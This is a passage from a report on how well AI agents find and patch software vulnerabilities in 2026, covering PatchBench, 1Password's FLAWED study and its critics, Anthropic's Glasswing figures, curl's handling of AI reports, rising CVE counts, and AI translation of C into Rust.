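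In about half of Codex's failures, as in the mruby case, the agent added a check near the crash that did not cover other routes to the same flaw. In other failures, the agent changed the program's results. One agent removed an overflow by deleting a whole feature of a network tool. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that the program refused valid input.

Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only because their output differed from a single reference version. Although a correct repair can differ from the reference, all 18 were bad repairs. The checks more often made the opposite error of accepting flawed patches. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place. Correcting for this would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

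These checks are also better than those most maintainers have. A newly discovered flaw has no fixed version to compare a patch with. A maintainer can generate more crashing inputs and compare the program's behaviour before and after the patch, but can't tell from this whether a change in behaviour was part of the correct repair.

### 1Password's study and its critics

The least favourable results come from the password manager company 1Password. In August 2026 its new research group published Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, usually called FLAWED. The group chose six serious flaws in well-known software, including the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser. The software's maintainers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes. The group also chose only flaws whose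 proper fix was complicated and involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to patch each flaw 540 times. The researchers varied the working conditions and the instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. They discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the published fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 attempts closed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance. Another 20.1% closed it but altered the program's behaviour, and the other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Most of these failures were incomplete repairs. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that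 49.3% of all the patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

In September, Trail of Bits published a post calling the study misleading. Wheeler summarises its main points in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Some of the prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the models ran on default settings rather than at their highest level of reasoning. Of the 3,067 patches Trail of Bits examined, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. Trail of Bits said that 86% was far too generous as a success rate, because blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

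1Password revised its post in October. The new version keeps the main figures and does not name Trail of Bits, but its title now specifies that the study concerns complex and novel flaws. It also breaks down the results by the quality of the guidance, with clean fixes making up 31% of patches when the guidance was correct and carefully checked, and 15% when it was wrong. The company says it imitated constraints that developers plausibly work under, and accepts that these may have limited what the tools could do.

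Both sides have an interest in the result. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. FLAWED criticises two patches from that project. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) says all three of FLAWED's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work there, found arithmetic errors in FLAWED and complained that it ignored earlier research.

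The 26% and 86% figures measure different things. 1Password itself graded 46% of the patches as closing the flaw completely, including those that changed the program's behaviour. A patch can block the one exploit that a tester tries and still leave another route open, so both 46% and 86% could be right. There is a similar gap in PatchBench, where Codex stopped 97% of the crashes but fully repaired 59% of the flaws.

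Trail of Bits is right that the prompts affected the result. Testing bad guidance was reasonable, because real developers sometimes misdiagnose a flaw and pass the mistake on to an agent. But the 26% is an average over the mixture of good and bad instructions the researchers happened to choose, and a different mixture would have given a different number. Bad guidance also doesn't fully explain the low score, since the score with good guidance was only 31%.

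The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that according to the paper itself these grades matched human judgement only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a particular bug, and the graders caught it in only 24. Many Chrome patches that the graders called clean had only moved the flaw elsewhere. These errors make the models look better than they were, so they don't support the view that FLAWED was too harsh. The post also quotes a fix rate of 65% with correct guidance, which is hard to reconcile with 1Password's revised figure of less than half that. Grades this unreliable make it unwise to rely on any of the exact percentages.

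### Why none of these is a general success rate

FLAWED and PatchBench deliberately selected difficult flaws. FLAWED chose flaws that needed a complicated fix, and PatchBench chose flaws that had to be fixed somewhere other than where the crash occurred. This is a sensible way to learn where agents fail, but many flaws in everyday software are easier to fix. The last-name program at the start of this report needs one length check, where the crash occurs. Wheeler, who otherwise warns against trusting AI patches, notes that many flaws need only a local change and that AI can be especially good at those. DARPA's planted flaws were more varied, and the agents of early 2026 repaired up to 71% of them.

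The share of flaws an agent patches correctly depends as much on the mix of simple and complicated flaws as on the agent's skill. In a hypothetical example, an agent correctly repairs 90% of simple flaws and 30% of complicated ones. If three quarters of the reported flaws are simple, 75% of its patches are correct. If only a quarter are simple, the share falls to 45%. Comparing the flaws AI fixes with those it adds requires this overall share, but nobody has measured it on a representative sample of reported flaws. Attackers may also care more about complicated flaws, because these are likely to stay open longest.

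The tests also measure patches before a maintainer has reviewed them. Careful review would catch many of the bad ones, but it takes work. 1Password's attempts cost between two and three dollars each, not counting the work of confirming that a patch was complete. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for a complicated flaw, a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. If so, AI patching saves little labour where expert labour is scarcest. Anthropic, which runs an AI bug-hunting programme called Project Glasswing, told 1Password that writing patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommends checking patches by running them rather than reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. PatchBench supports checking patches by running them, since testing with more inputs exposed many bad patches that looked fine on the supplied crash.

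### How good are human patches?

Human programmers also write bad patches, so a 59% success rate may be less poor than it sounds. None of these studies ran human patches for the same flaws through the same checks, so the results can't show whether replacing a human patch with an AI patch makes software safer or less safe.

PatchBench's existing patches can't show how often human developers miss the cause of a flaw. Its reference versions are based on the original developers' fixes, and the researchers dropped any task whose original fix missed the cause, so the remaining human patches would score close to 100%. Shen and colleagues confirm that developers sometimes miss the cause, but give no rate.

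FLAWED reports that the Linux maintainers' first fix for one of the six flaws contained a bug that also appeared in 248 of the AI patches. The maintainers corrected their fix in the next change. flyingpenguin adds that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, rejected an AI-assisted patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, but their patch introduced a new way to crash the program. Two cases that critics picked out afterwards don't establish a failure rate, but they show that experts working on important software make the same kinds of mistake as AI.

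The closest thing to a statistic comes from Terra Security, a company that searched public records for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or possible to bypass. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that such cases were rare and steady for years, but that in 2026 the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold.

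AI-written patches may have contributed to this, but the records don't show who or what wrote each fix. AI has also made it much easier to search for weaknesses in other people's patches, and a broken fix enters these records only if somebody notices it. Fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting are about four times as likely to appear in the records as other fixes from the same vendors, and Terra's researcher Oren Yomtov thinks this is because more people study them. The low rate before 2026 may therefore be due more to how few people were looking than to the quality of human patches.

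Yomtov's examples look much like the failures in the laboratory. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, patched a flaw by blocking links to certain addresses. The block missed other ways of writing the same addresses, and closing the gaps took three more advisories, the last in August. Yomtov also warns that attackers can learn from a narrow patch where the vulnerable code is and what its developers believed the problem to be. This applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the patch.

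A proper comparison of agents and human maintainers would not be difficult to design. Researchers could plant new flaws in several projects, have both agents and each project's experienced maintainers repair them, and ask reviewers to judge the patches without knowing who wrote them. The study would be expensive, mainly because of the reviewing. It could also test the arrangement most projects are likely to use, in which an agent writes the patch and a person decides whether to accept it.

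## The public record of AI-found flaws and their repair

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, provides the most detailed public figures on what happens to the flaws that AI systems report in real software. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

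### Glasswing's dashboard

Anthropic tracks the open-source part of the programme on a public dashboard. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, and maintainers had received reports on 1,862 of the confirmed findings. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. In total, 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knows, released patches for 629.

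Nearly two thirds of the reports had no independent check, and more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not been sent to maintainers. Some of those were already known, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything it and the firms have confirmed. The shortage of human time therefore starts before volunteer maintainers receive a report.

An earlier count appeared with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May.

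| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had led to a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported findings without a known patch tripled.

Many of the November reports were recent, so 12% understates how many will eventually lead to a patch. The May reports are a better guide because maintainers had more than five months to act on them. Even if all 629 patches were for findings that maintainers had received by late May, they would cover only 39% of those findings. The true share could be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to look for such fixes itself. Some of the unchecked reports were probably also wrong and needed no fix.

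Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, out of the 530 that Anthropic had reported as high or critical severity. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### What the 94.2% covers

Anthropic reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, which is the 6,009 confirmed findings divided by the 6,376 that the firms reviewed. The rate does not cover the other 31,590 candidates, including those that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample.

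Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines true positives broadly, to include duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The true-positive rate is therefore good evidence that Claude seldom invents bugs, at least among the findings that firms review, but it is much weaker evidence of how many findings lead to a useful repair.

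Real bugs can also be less serious than the model rates them. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among published findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%.

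### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers are using. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217, about a third of Anthropic's figure, and calls the result "a staggering failure."

The 217 comes from a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes only a code computed from the details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them. It reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes, which under the industry's usual rule is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If Anthropic marks a flaw as fixed only then, the ledger will always be missing the latest patches.

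That probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. In September, Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Under a 45-day rule, most of those 421 should have reached the ledger by November, but the ledger had gained only 15 patches. Garrity suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully.

The figure of 217 almost certainly undercounts repairs. VulnCheck's own search of CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes found 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. A comparison with the 5,087 reported findings would be a fairer measure of how well reporting leads to repair.

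Anthropic labels a ledger entry a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, and withdraws entries that duplicate an issue somebody else had reported. Duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, 23% of all entries in the ledger. VulnCheck also criticizes Anthropic over this rise, taking it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. Given how Anthropic uses the label, the figure instead shows how often Claude models find the same flaw twice. Garrity's count of 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is a better measure of overlap with other people's work.

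Both companies have a commercial interest here. VulnCheck sells products that help customers decide which flaws to fix first, and these are worth more if most AI-found flaws can safely wait. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. They agree on the main fact, that finding flaws has become much easier than getting them fixed, and VulnCheck also accepts that AI is effective at finding them.

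### Repairs that outsiders can't count

The dashboard leaves out everything Glasswing's partners found in their own software. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these flaws. Anthropic gives no total for how many the partners have fixed. Mozilla, unusually, has published a number for Firefox.

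Repair seems to go faster when an organisation owns the code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. That is over three times as many as the open-source projects had patched by November. A company can change its own program directly, whereas someone who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to report it privately and then wait for a volunteer to fix it. The 2,100 figure comes from the seller and isn't broken down by severity, and the laboratory tests suggest that some of the patches were incomplete. Even so, the public record must be missing a large share of AI-assisted repairs.

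Large companies can also pay for the human labour that repair still needs, while most open-source projects have no comparable resources. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a news report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

### How the reports changed curl

The best account from a project that receives such reports comes from curl, a tool and software library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about the reports.

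In September 2025, the curl project was getting three or four security reports a week. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), a team of seven maintainers assessed each one, which could take anywhere from hours to several days, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. Many of the AI-written reports from this period were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk by Stenberg (2026), includes one about a function that did not exist, with an invented crash as proof. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

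Then the reports improved. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, described them as typically accurate, though far too long, and wrote that made-up ones had practically disappeared since the spring. Many came with a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI in some way. Some people wanted curl to ignore them, but Stenberg argued that this would leave users exposed to real flaws.

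Accurate reports take more work than false ones because the maintainers can't dismiss them. Stenberg says in his talk that each issue takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. The scarce resource in curl's case is therefore the judgement of people who know the code well enough to decide whether a bug endangers anyone. AI systems are weak at this, although Stenberg says human reporters are too.

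In late October, the project received about ten new reports a day for several days in a row, Stenberg (2026) wrote in a weekly email. That was roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier. The project had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting and decided to change its rules.

Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, before a fix exists. Only high and critical ones stay private. The change affects nearly all reports, since more than 90% of past ones were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help to assess the reports and check each fix before release. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and says the team saw no way to avoid this. The key maintainers were all overloaded, and Stenberg described the change as a matter of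 survival. A count of patches doesn't include this drawback of AI bug hunting.

### Forty-five reports in one email

Soon after the change, curl received a large batch of reports from Anthropic. One of its maintainers had signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic regularly scans open-source projects and sends them the results. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

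| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The one in the last row recommended a change that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of these reports, 91% identified a real problem but 89% were not vulnerabilities, so the batch could be cited both for and against AI bug hunting. The first figure is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, although outside firms had not reviewed this batch. The second partly reflects a stricter standard at curl, which has started to reject flaws that it considers too far-fetched to hurt anyone. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified problems as vulnerabilities much too readily. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports to curl were ordinary bugs.

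Several of the reports came with patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, the team still had to deal with 11 of the 41 real problems and had not started on the 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

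Curl's experience may not be typical, because curl is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. SecurityWeek reported in May that none of the 188 CVEs assigned to curl by then was publicly known to have been exploited. AI has found more serious flaws in other projects. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user's browser. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw.

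### Do different tools find the same flaws?

The models of flaw discovery depend on how much different searchers' finds overlap, and curl offers some evidence. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in the code. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). The article advertises AISLE's product, but the CVEs are real. Anthropic's scan in November led to five more confirmed flaws.

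A report of no flaws from one tool is therefore poor evidence that a program is clean, even if the tool is among the best available. AISLE's system found flaws that two leading tools had missed, and Anthropic later found others, perhaps in newer code or with a different model. However, Stenberg said in his talk that duplicates are a growing problem when several people run the same tools, and nearly a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger repeat another of its own findings. These results are roughly what we would expect if similar models find many of the same flaws and systems of different design overlap less. If so, defenders who want to find the flaws that attackers will find should use several tools, including those that attackers are likely to use.

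### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Glasswing is a small part of a larger increase in reported CVEs. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. As late as the summer, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 for the full year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. The 442 CVEs attributed to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the total.

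Software companies' own releases show the same growth. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, a record at the time. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

CVE counts can double in a year without software becoming twice as bad, because they also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Suppose a program unchanged since 2015 got two CVEs in 2025 and 20 in 2026 because someone used an AI system to search it for flaws. The program is no worse than it was, and it will be better once its users install the fixes.

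Several other things affect the count. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organisations clearing their backlogs of unprocessed flaws, and to open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in the count often just means people were on holiday or ill. Trivial flaws also get CVEs. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity reports to curl, but a reporter can appeal, and another body may then assign a CVE anyway. As the total has grown, the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

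New code may also be adding flaws, and APNIC lists the growth of software among the causes of the surge. To separate this effect from that of better searching, researchers would have to date when each flaw entered its program, as Ozment and Schechter did by hand for OpenBSD. If most of the flaws found in 2026 are in code written before AI tools were common, the surge is mainly due to better searching. Curl's maintainers work out when each of their vulnerabilities was introduced, so such dating is possible for at least some projects.

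### How many of them attackers use

VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and that this share has stayed steady as the total has risen. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. An earlier VulnCheck report gave 1% for 2025, or 422 of more than 40,000 flaws, according to CyberScoop. The two percentages may not be calculated the same way, so they aren't good evidence of a rise in the share.

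Other counts of exploited flaws have also risen, though by less than the number of CVEs. Google's security researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). At that pace, the full-year total would be about two thirds higher than in 2025. The US government's list of flaws under attack had gained 324 entries by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025 (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026). These lists use different standards and include only attacks that somebody noticed.

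Only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs are known to have been exploited, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the programme's warnings were exaggerated. That may be partly right, since many of the flaws were minor. But the rate would also be low if the programme were achieving its purpose of finding flaws and getting them fixed before attackers use them.

### AI agents in published security fixes

The evidence so far concerns AI systems that find flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) examines how often they help repair them, using the security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 2026. An advisory often links to the commit that fixed the flaw. The researchers checked whether those commits credited an AI agent or came from an agent's account, the same kinds of trace used in the census of AI commits. They discarded 29 advisories because human programmers named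 Devin could be mistaken for the AI agent of that name.

The study found 469 advisories with some trace of an AI agent. In 448 of these, a linked commit credited an agent directly, most often Claude. In the other 21, the commit only added settings or instructions for an agent.

The share of advisories with such traces rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. Of the flaws agents repaired, 53% were of high or critical severity, compared with 50% of others published at the same time.

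These percentages are probably too low, because merging can erase an agent's name, as it did in the census, and many advisories don't link to a commit. Some error also inflates them, because a linked commit may contain a test or other related change rather than the fix itself. The study shows that maintainers already accept agents' help with serious flaws, but it didn't check whether the fixes worked.

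### From an upstream fix to an installed one

Several things can delay a fix on its way from the original project to the computers that run the software.

Users have to hear about a fix before they can apply it. Once GitHub has reviewed an advisory, it can automatically alert projects that use the affected code. Segal and colleagues found that reviewers had fallen behind since about May 2026. For advisories that begin on GitHub, the median wait for review was 0.4 days from July 2022 to August 2025. It was 6.0 days in the study's comparison group, where most advisories were from 2026. The share reviewed within a day fell from 70% to 21%. The surge in findings may therefore be delaying warnings about all flaws, whoever found them.

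The fix may also be missing from the version that people use. Maintainers normally repair the newest development version first, then copy the repair to each release they still support, a step known as backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, which sells cloud security, searched open-source projects for repairs that had never reached a release. He said the search returned thousands of results (interview in Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). In the worst cases, the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw and named the advisory in the public commit. Anyone who reads the project's history can then learn about a flaw that is still open in the latest release.

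Nisimi's total is a rough spoken figure, and some of the results may turn out to be harmless. But the cause he describes is believable, because copying a fix to old releases is dull manual work that small teams forget or never automate. AI could do this well, since the correct repair already exists and somebody only has to notice that it's missing from the old releases.

Users can't always install a released fix themselves. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines. The company asked for help upgrading it and was refused. That copy comes with Windows, so the company depends on Microsoft to update it. Curl also runs in cars and household appliances, where a fix arrives only if the manufacturer sends out new software. Some manufacturers stop doing so after a few years, and for those devices the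 installed share in the accounting stays at zero.

Many parties have to act to repair a flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could, in some conditions, let a stranger run code on a server. An audit in 2024 had led to early signs of the problem behind one of them, but the project lacked resources and had to find a repair that wouldn't break other software. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) stresses that distributors, hosting companies and server owners still had to do their part after the release.

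Delays in repair help attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the increase in exploitation during 2026 mainly to quick attacks on dangerous flaws that vendors had already disclosed, rather than to a large number of unknown ones. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to search for new flaws. Stenberg similarly reports that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers using AI look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the repairs.

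Organisations were much slower than that in 2025. In Verizon's data, they took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw already under attack, about as long as the 45 days that finders usually wait after a patch before publishing the details. That wait offers less protection if an attacker's AI can work out the details from the patch.

Installing patches faster would help, but it risks causing outages. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that connects the outages to hurried patching. An organisation that tests each patch first avoids some of these failures, but its systems stay vulnerable during testing. Microsoft alone issued more than 1,400 fixes in a month, more than most organisations can test thoroughly.

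## Translating C into memory-safe languages

Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw after someone has found it, a complete translation into a memory-safe language removes a program's memory flaws without anyone having to find them, because the new language rules them out. People still have to install the new version.

The difference matters most for flaws that are hard to find. In the earlier example of a program with 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, ordinary searchers missed most of the hard ones. If all 100 were memory-safety flaws, translating the program into safe Rust would remove all of them.

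Cost has been the main obstacle to translation. Hurley (2024) quotes Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's translation programme, saying that organisations can't afford enough people to rewrite their old code by hand. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. There is a lot to rewrite. A report published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre found that 55% of the code in 172 critical open-source projects was in memory-unsafe languages.

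### What Rust's rules prevent

A C program allocates memory, uses it and then frees it, and the programmer has to get the order right. If the program frees memory but keeps the address, it may later write to memory that another part of the program is now using, a mistake called use after free.

In Rust, every piece of data has exactly one owner, which is a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the memory automatically, and only once. Other code can borrow the data through a reference, but the compiler rejects code in which a reference outlasts its data, or in which one part of the program can change the data while another part can read or change it.

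Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first customer in a list and then adds another customer. If the list has run out of space, the program moves it to a larger block of memory, and the reference still points to the old block, which has been freed. A C compiler accepts this code, but Rust's compiler rejects it because the list changes while a reference to part of it is still in use.

The compiler can't check everything in advance, so Rust also checks list positions while the program runs, and stops the program if it tries to access the 25th item in a list of 20.

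Some jobs don't fit these rules, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. For these, programmers can mark a section of code as unsafe and use raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there, as Vander Stoep points out, but a mistake can corrupt memory that safe code relies on. The one memory flaw that Google found in Android's Rust was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image library. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable by leaving guard areas around the data.

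Even if unsafe Rust had as many memory flaws per line as C, Rust code overall would have 25 times fewer. With 4% of the code unsafe and 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of C, a million lines of Rust would contain 40. Google has found one memory flaw in Android's five million lines of Rust, which would contain about 200 at that rate.

A faithful translation preserves logic errors. If a document server lets any logged-in user open anyone's files, its Rust version will too. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed systems around the world, was in a library written in Java, which is already memory-safe. Rust programs can also crash. Wallach mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 that happened because Rust code assumed a value would be present when it wasn't. GrammaTech's *Open-Source Software Security* adds that memory safety doesn't prevent faults in the compiler or the hardware.

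### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA's TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automate the translation fully. DARPA wants code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write, so a translation that is mostly unsafe code would not meet the goal.

Six teams began work in June 2025, some relying mainly on machine learning and others mainly on programming language theory. Intel and the software research company Galois each have a team. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a third team, from four universities in the US and Britain, which received $5 million.

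MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. It began with very small C programs written for the tests, and Wallach thought it was too early to name winners based on those. The second set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they do things that are awkward to express in Rust.

Intel published its results on this second set in August 2026. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports that translations by Intel's tool passed every test for 73 of the 80 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 63 with GPT-5.4. When the tool could see test results during translation and try again, the numbers rose to 75 and 70.

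These scores are good, but the programs are small. Even the largest project is tiny compared with the software DARPA hopes to replace. Some projects also have only one test, so passing every test may not mean much.

### Faithful but unsafe, or safe but unfaithful

The older way to translate C uses fixed rules. The best-known tool, c2rust, replaces each C construct with a Rust equivalent. In Wallach's example, it turns a three-line program that greets the user by name into more than 30 lines of Rust. Nearly all of the work happens in unsafe sections, and the translated program, like the original, crashes if the user gives no name.

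c2rust gives similar results on larger programs. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) ran it on six programs. After some manual repairs, four of the translations passed every test. But the Rust was about 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as the C, and each translation declared more than 1,000 raw pointers. Code like this doesn't get Rust's protection, so it is useful mainly as a starting point.

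Language models, by contrast, write short, safe Rust that a person might have written, but they may change what the program does. The problems listed in Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* also include compiler errors, invented code and programs too long for a model to process at once. Galois' tool CRISP therefore combines the two methods. It rewrites a program in small steps, using conventional program analysis to guide the language model and check each step.

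Intel's IDEAS gives the model even less freedom. Ordinary software maps the program's dependencies and gives the model one function or data structure at a time, with examples of how the rest of the C code uses it. A Rust compiler setting rejects any unsafe code in the translation. The tool then adds a temporary layer that lets the old C and new Rust run together, so it can test a partly translated program.

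Intel also tried the tool on a much larger program, a command-line example for libgit2, a library for tracking changes to code. The C version had about 112,000 lines. Arvinte and Cornelius left out the existing tests to see how hard it would be to repair a translation that only the compiler had checked. The Rust version compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file-handling functions as empty placeholders. Elsewhere, the translated code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so the result was always "different".

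Repairing this took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 of model time. Afterward, the standard benchmark ran without crashing, and one of the commands gave exactly the same output as the original on a large project. These results don't establish that the other commands are correct, because a wrong comparison doesn't cause a crash if the program can continue with the wrong answer.

### Six interpreters

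The most thorough published test of a translator on real programs is Wang and colleagues' June 2026 study of their system, Reboot. They used it to translate interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Memory flaws in interpreters are dangerous because interpreters often run code from strangers.

Reboot first simplifies the C program. It removes features one at a time until the interpreter can do little more than print a line of text, and checks that each reduced version works. It then translates the simplest version into Rust and puts the features back one by one. Some agents write code while others test it, review it and decide what to do next. When they get stuck, a person gives advice in plain language, which takes about five minutes.

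All six translations contained no unsafe code and passed all the tests available to Reboot. The researchers also wrote separate tests, which they kept hidden until the end.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Hidden tests passed | Human interventions | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 91.8% | 8 | $950 |
| awk | 6,332 | 78.8% | 1 | $714 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 78.6% | 1 | $463 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 74.8% | 4 | $958 |
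| picoc | 8,486 | 69.5% | 4 | $971 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 61.6% | 11 | $1,782 |

The most important result is that the translations passed 100% of the known tests but only 62% to 92% of the hidden ones. The Rust version of mujs, which runs JavaScript, also failed about one in six of the 9,853 official JavaScript tests that the C version passes, enough that a website owner who switched to it would soon notice.

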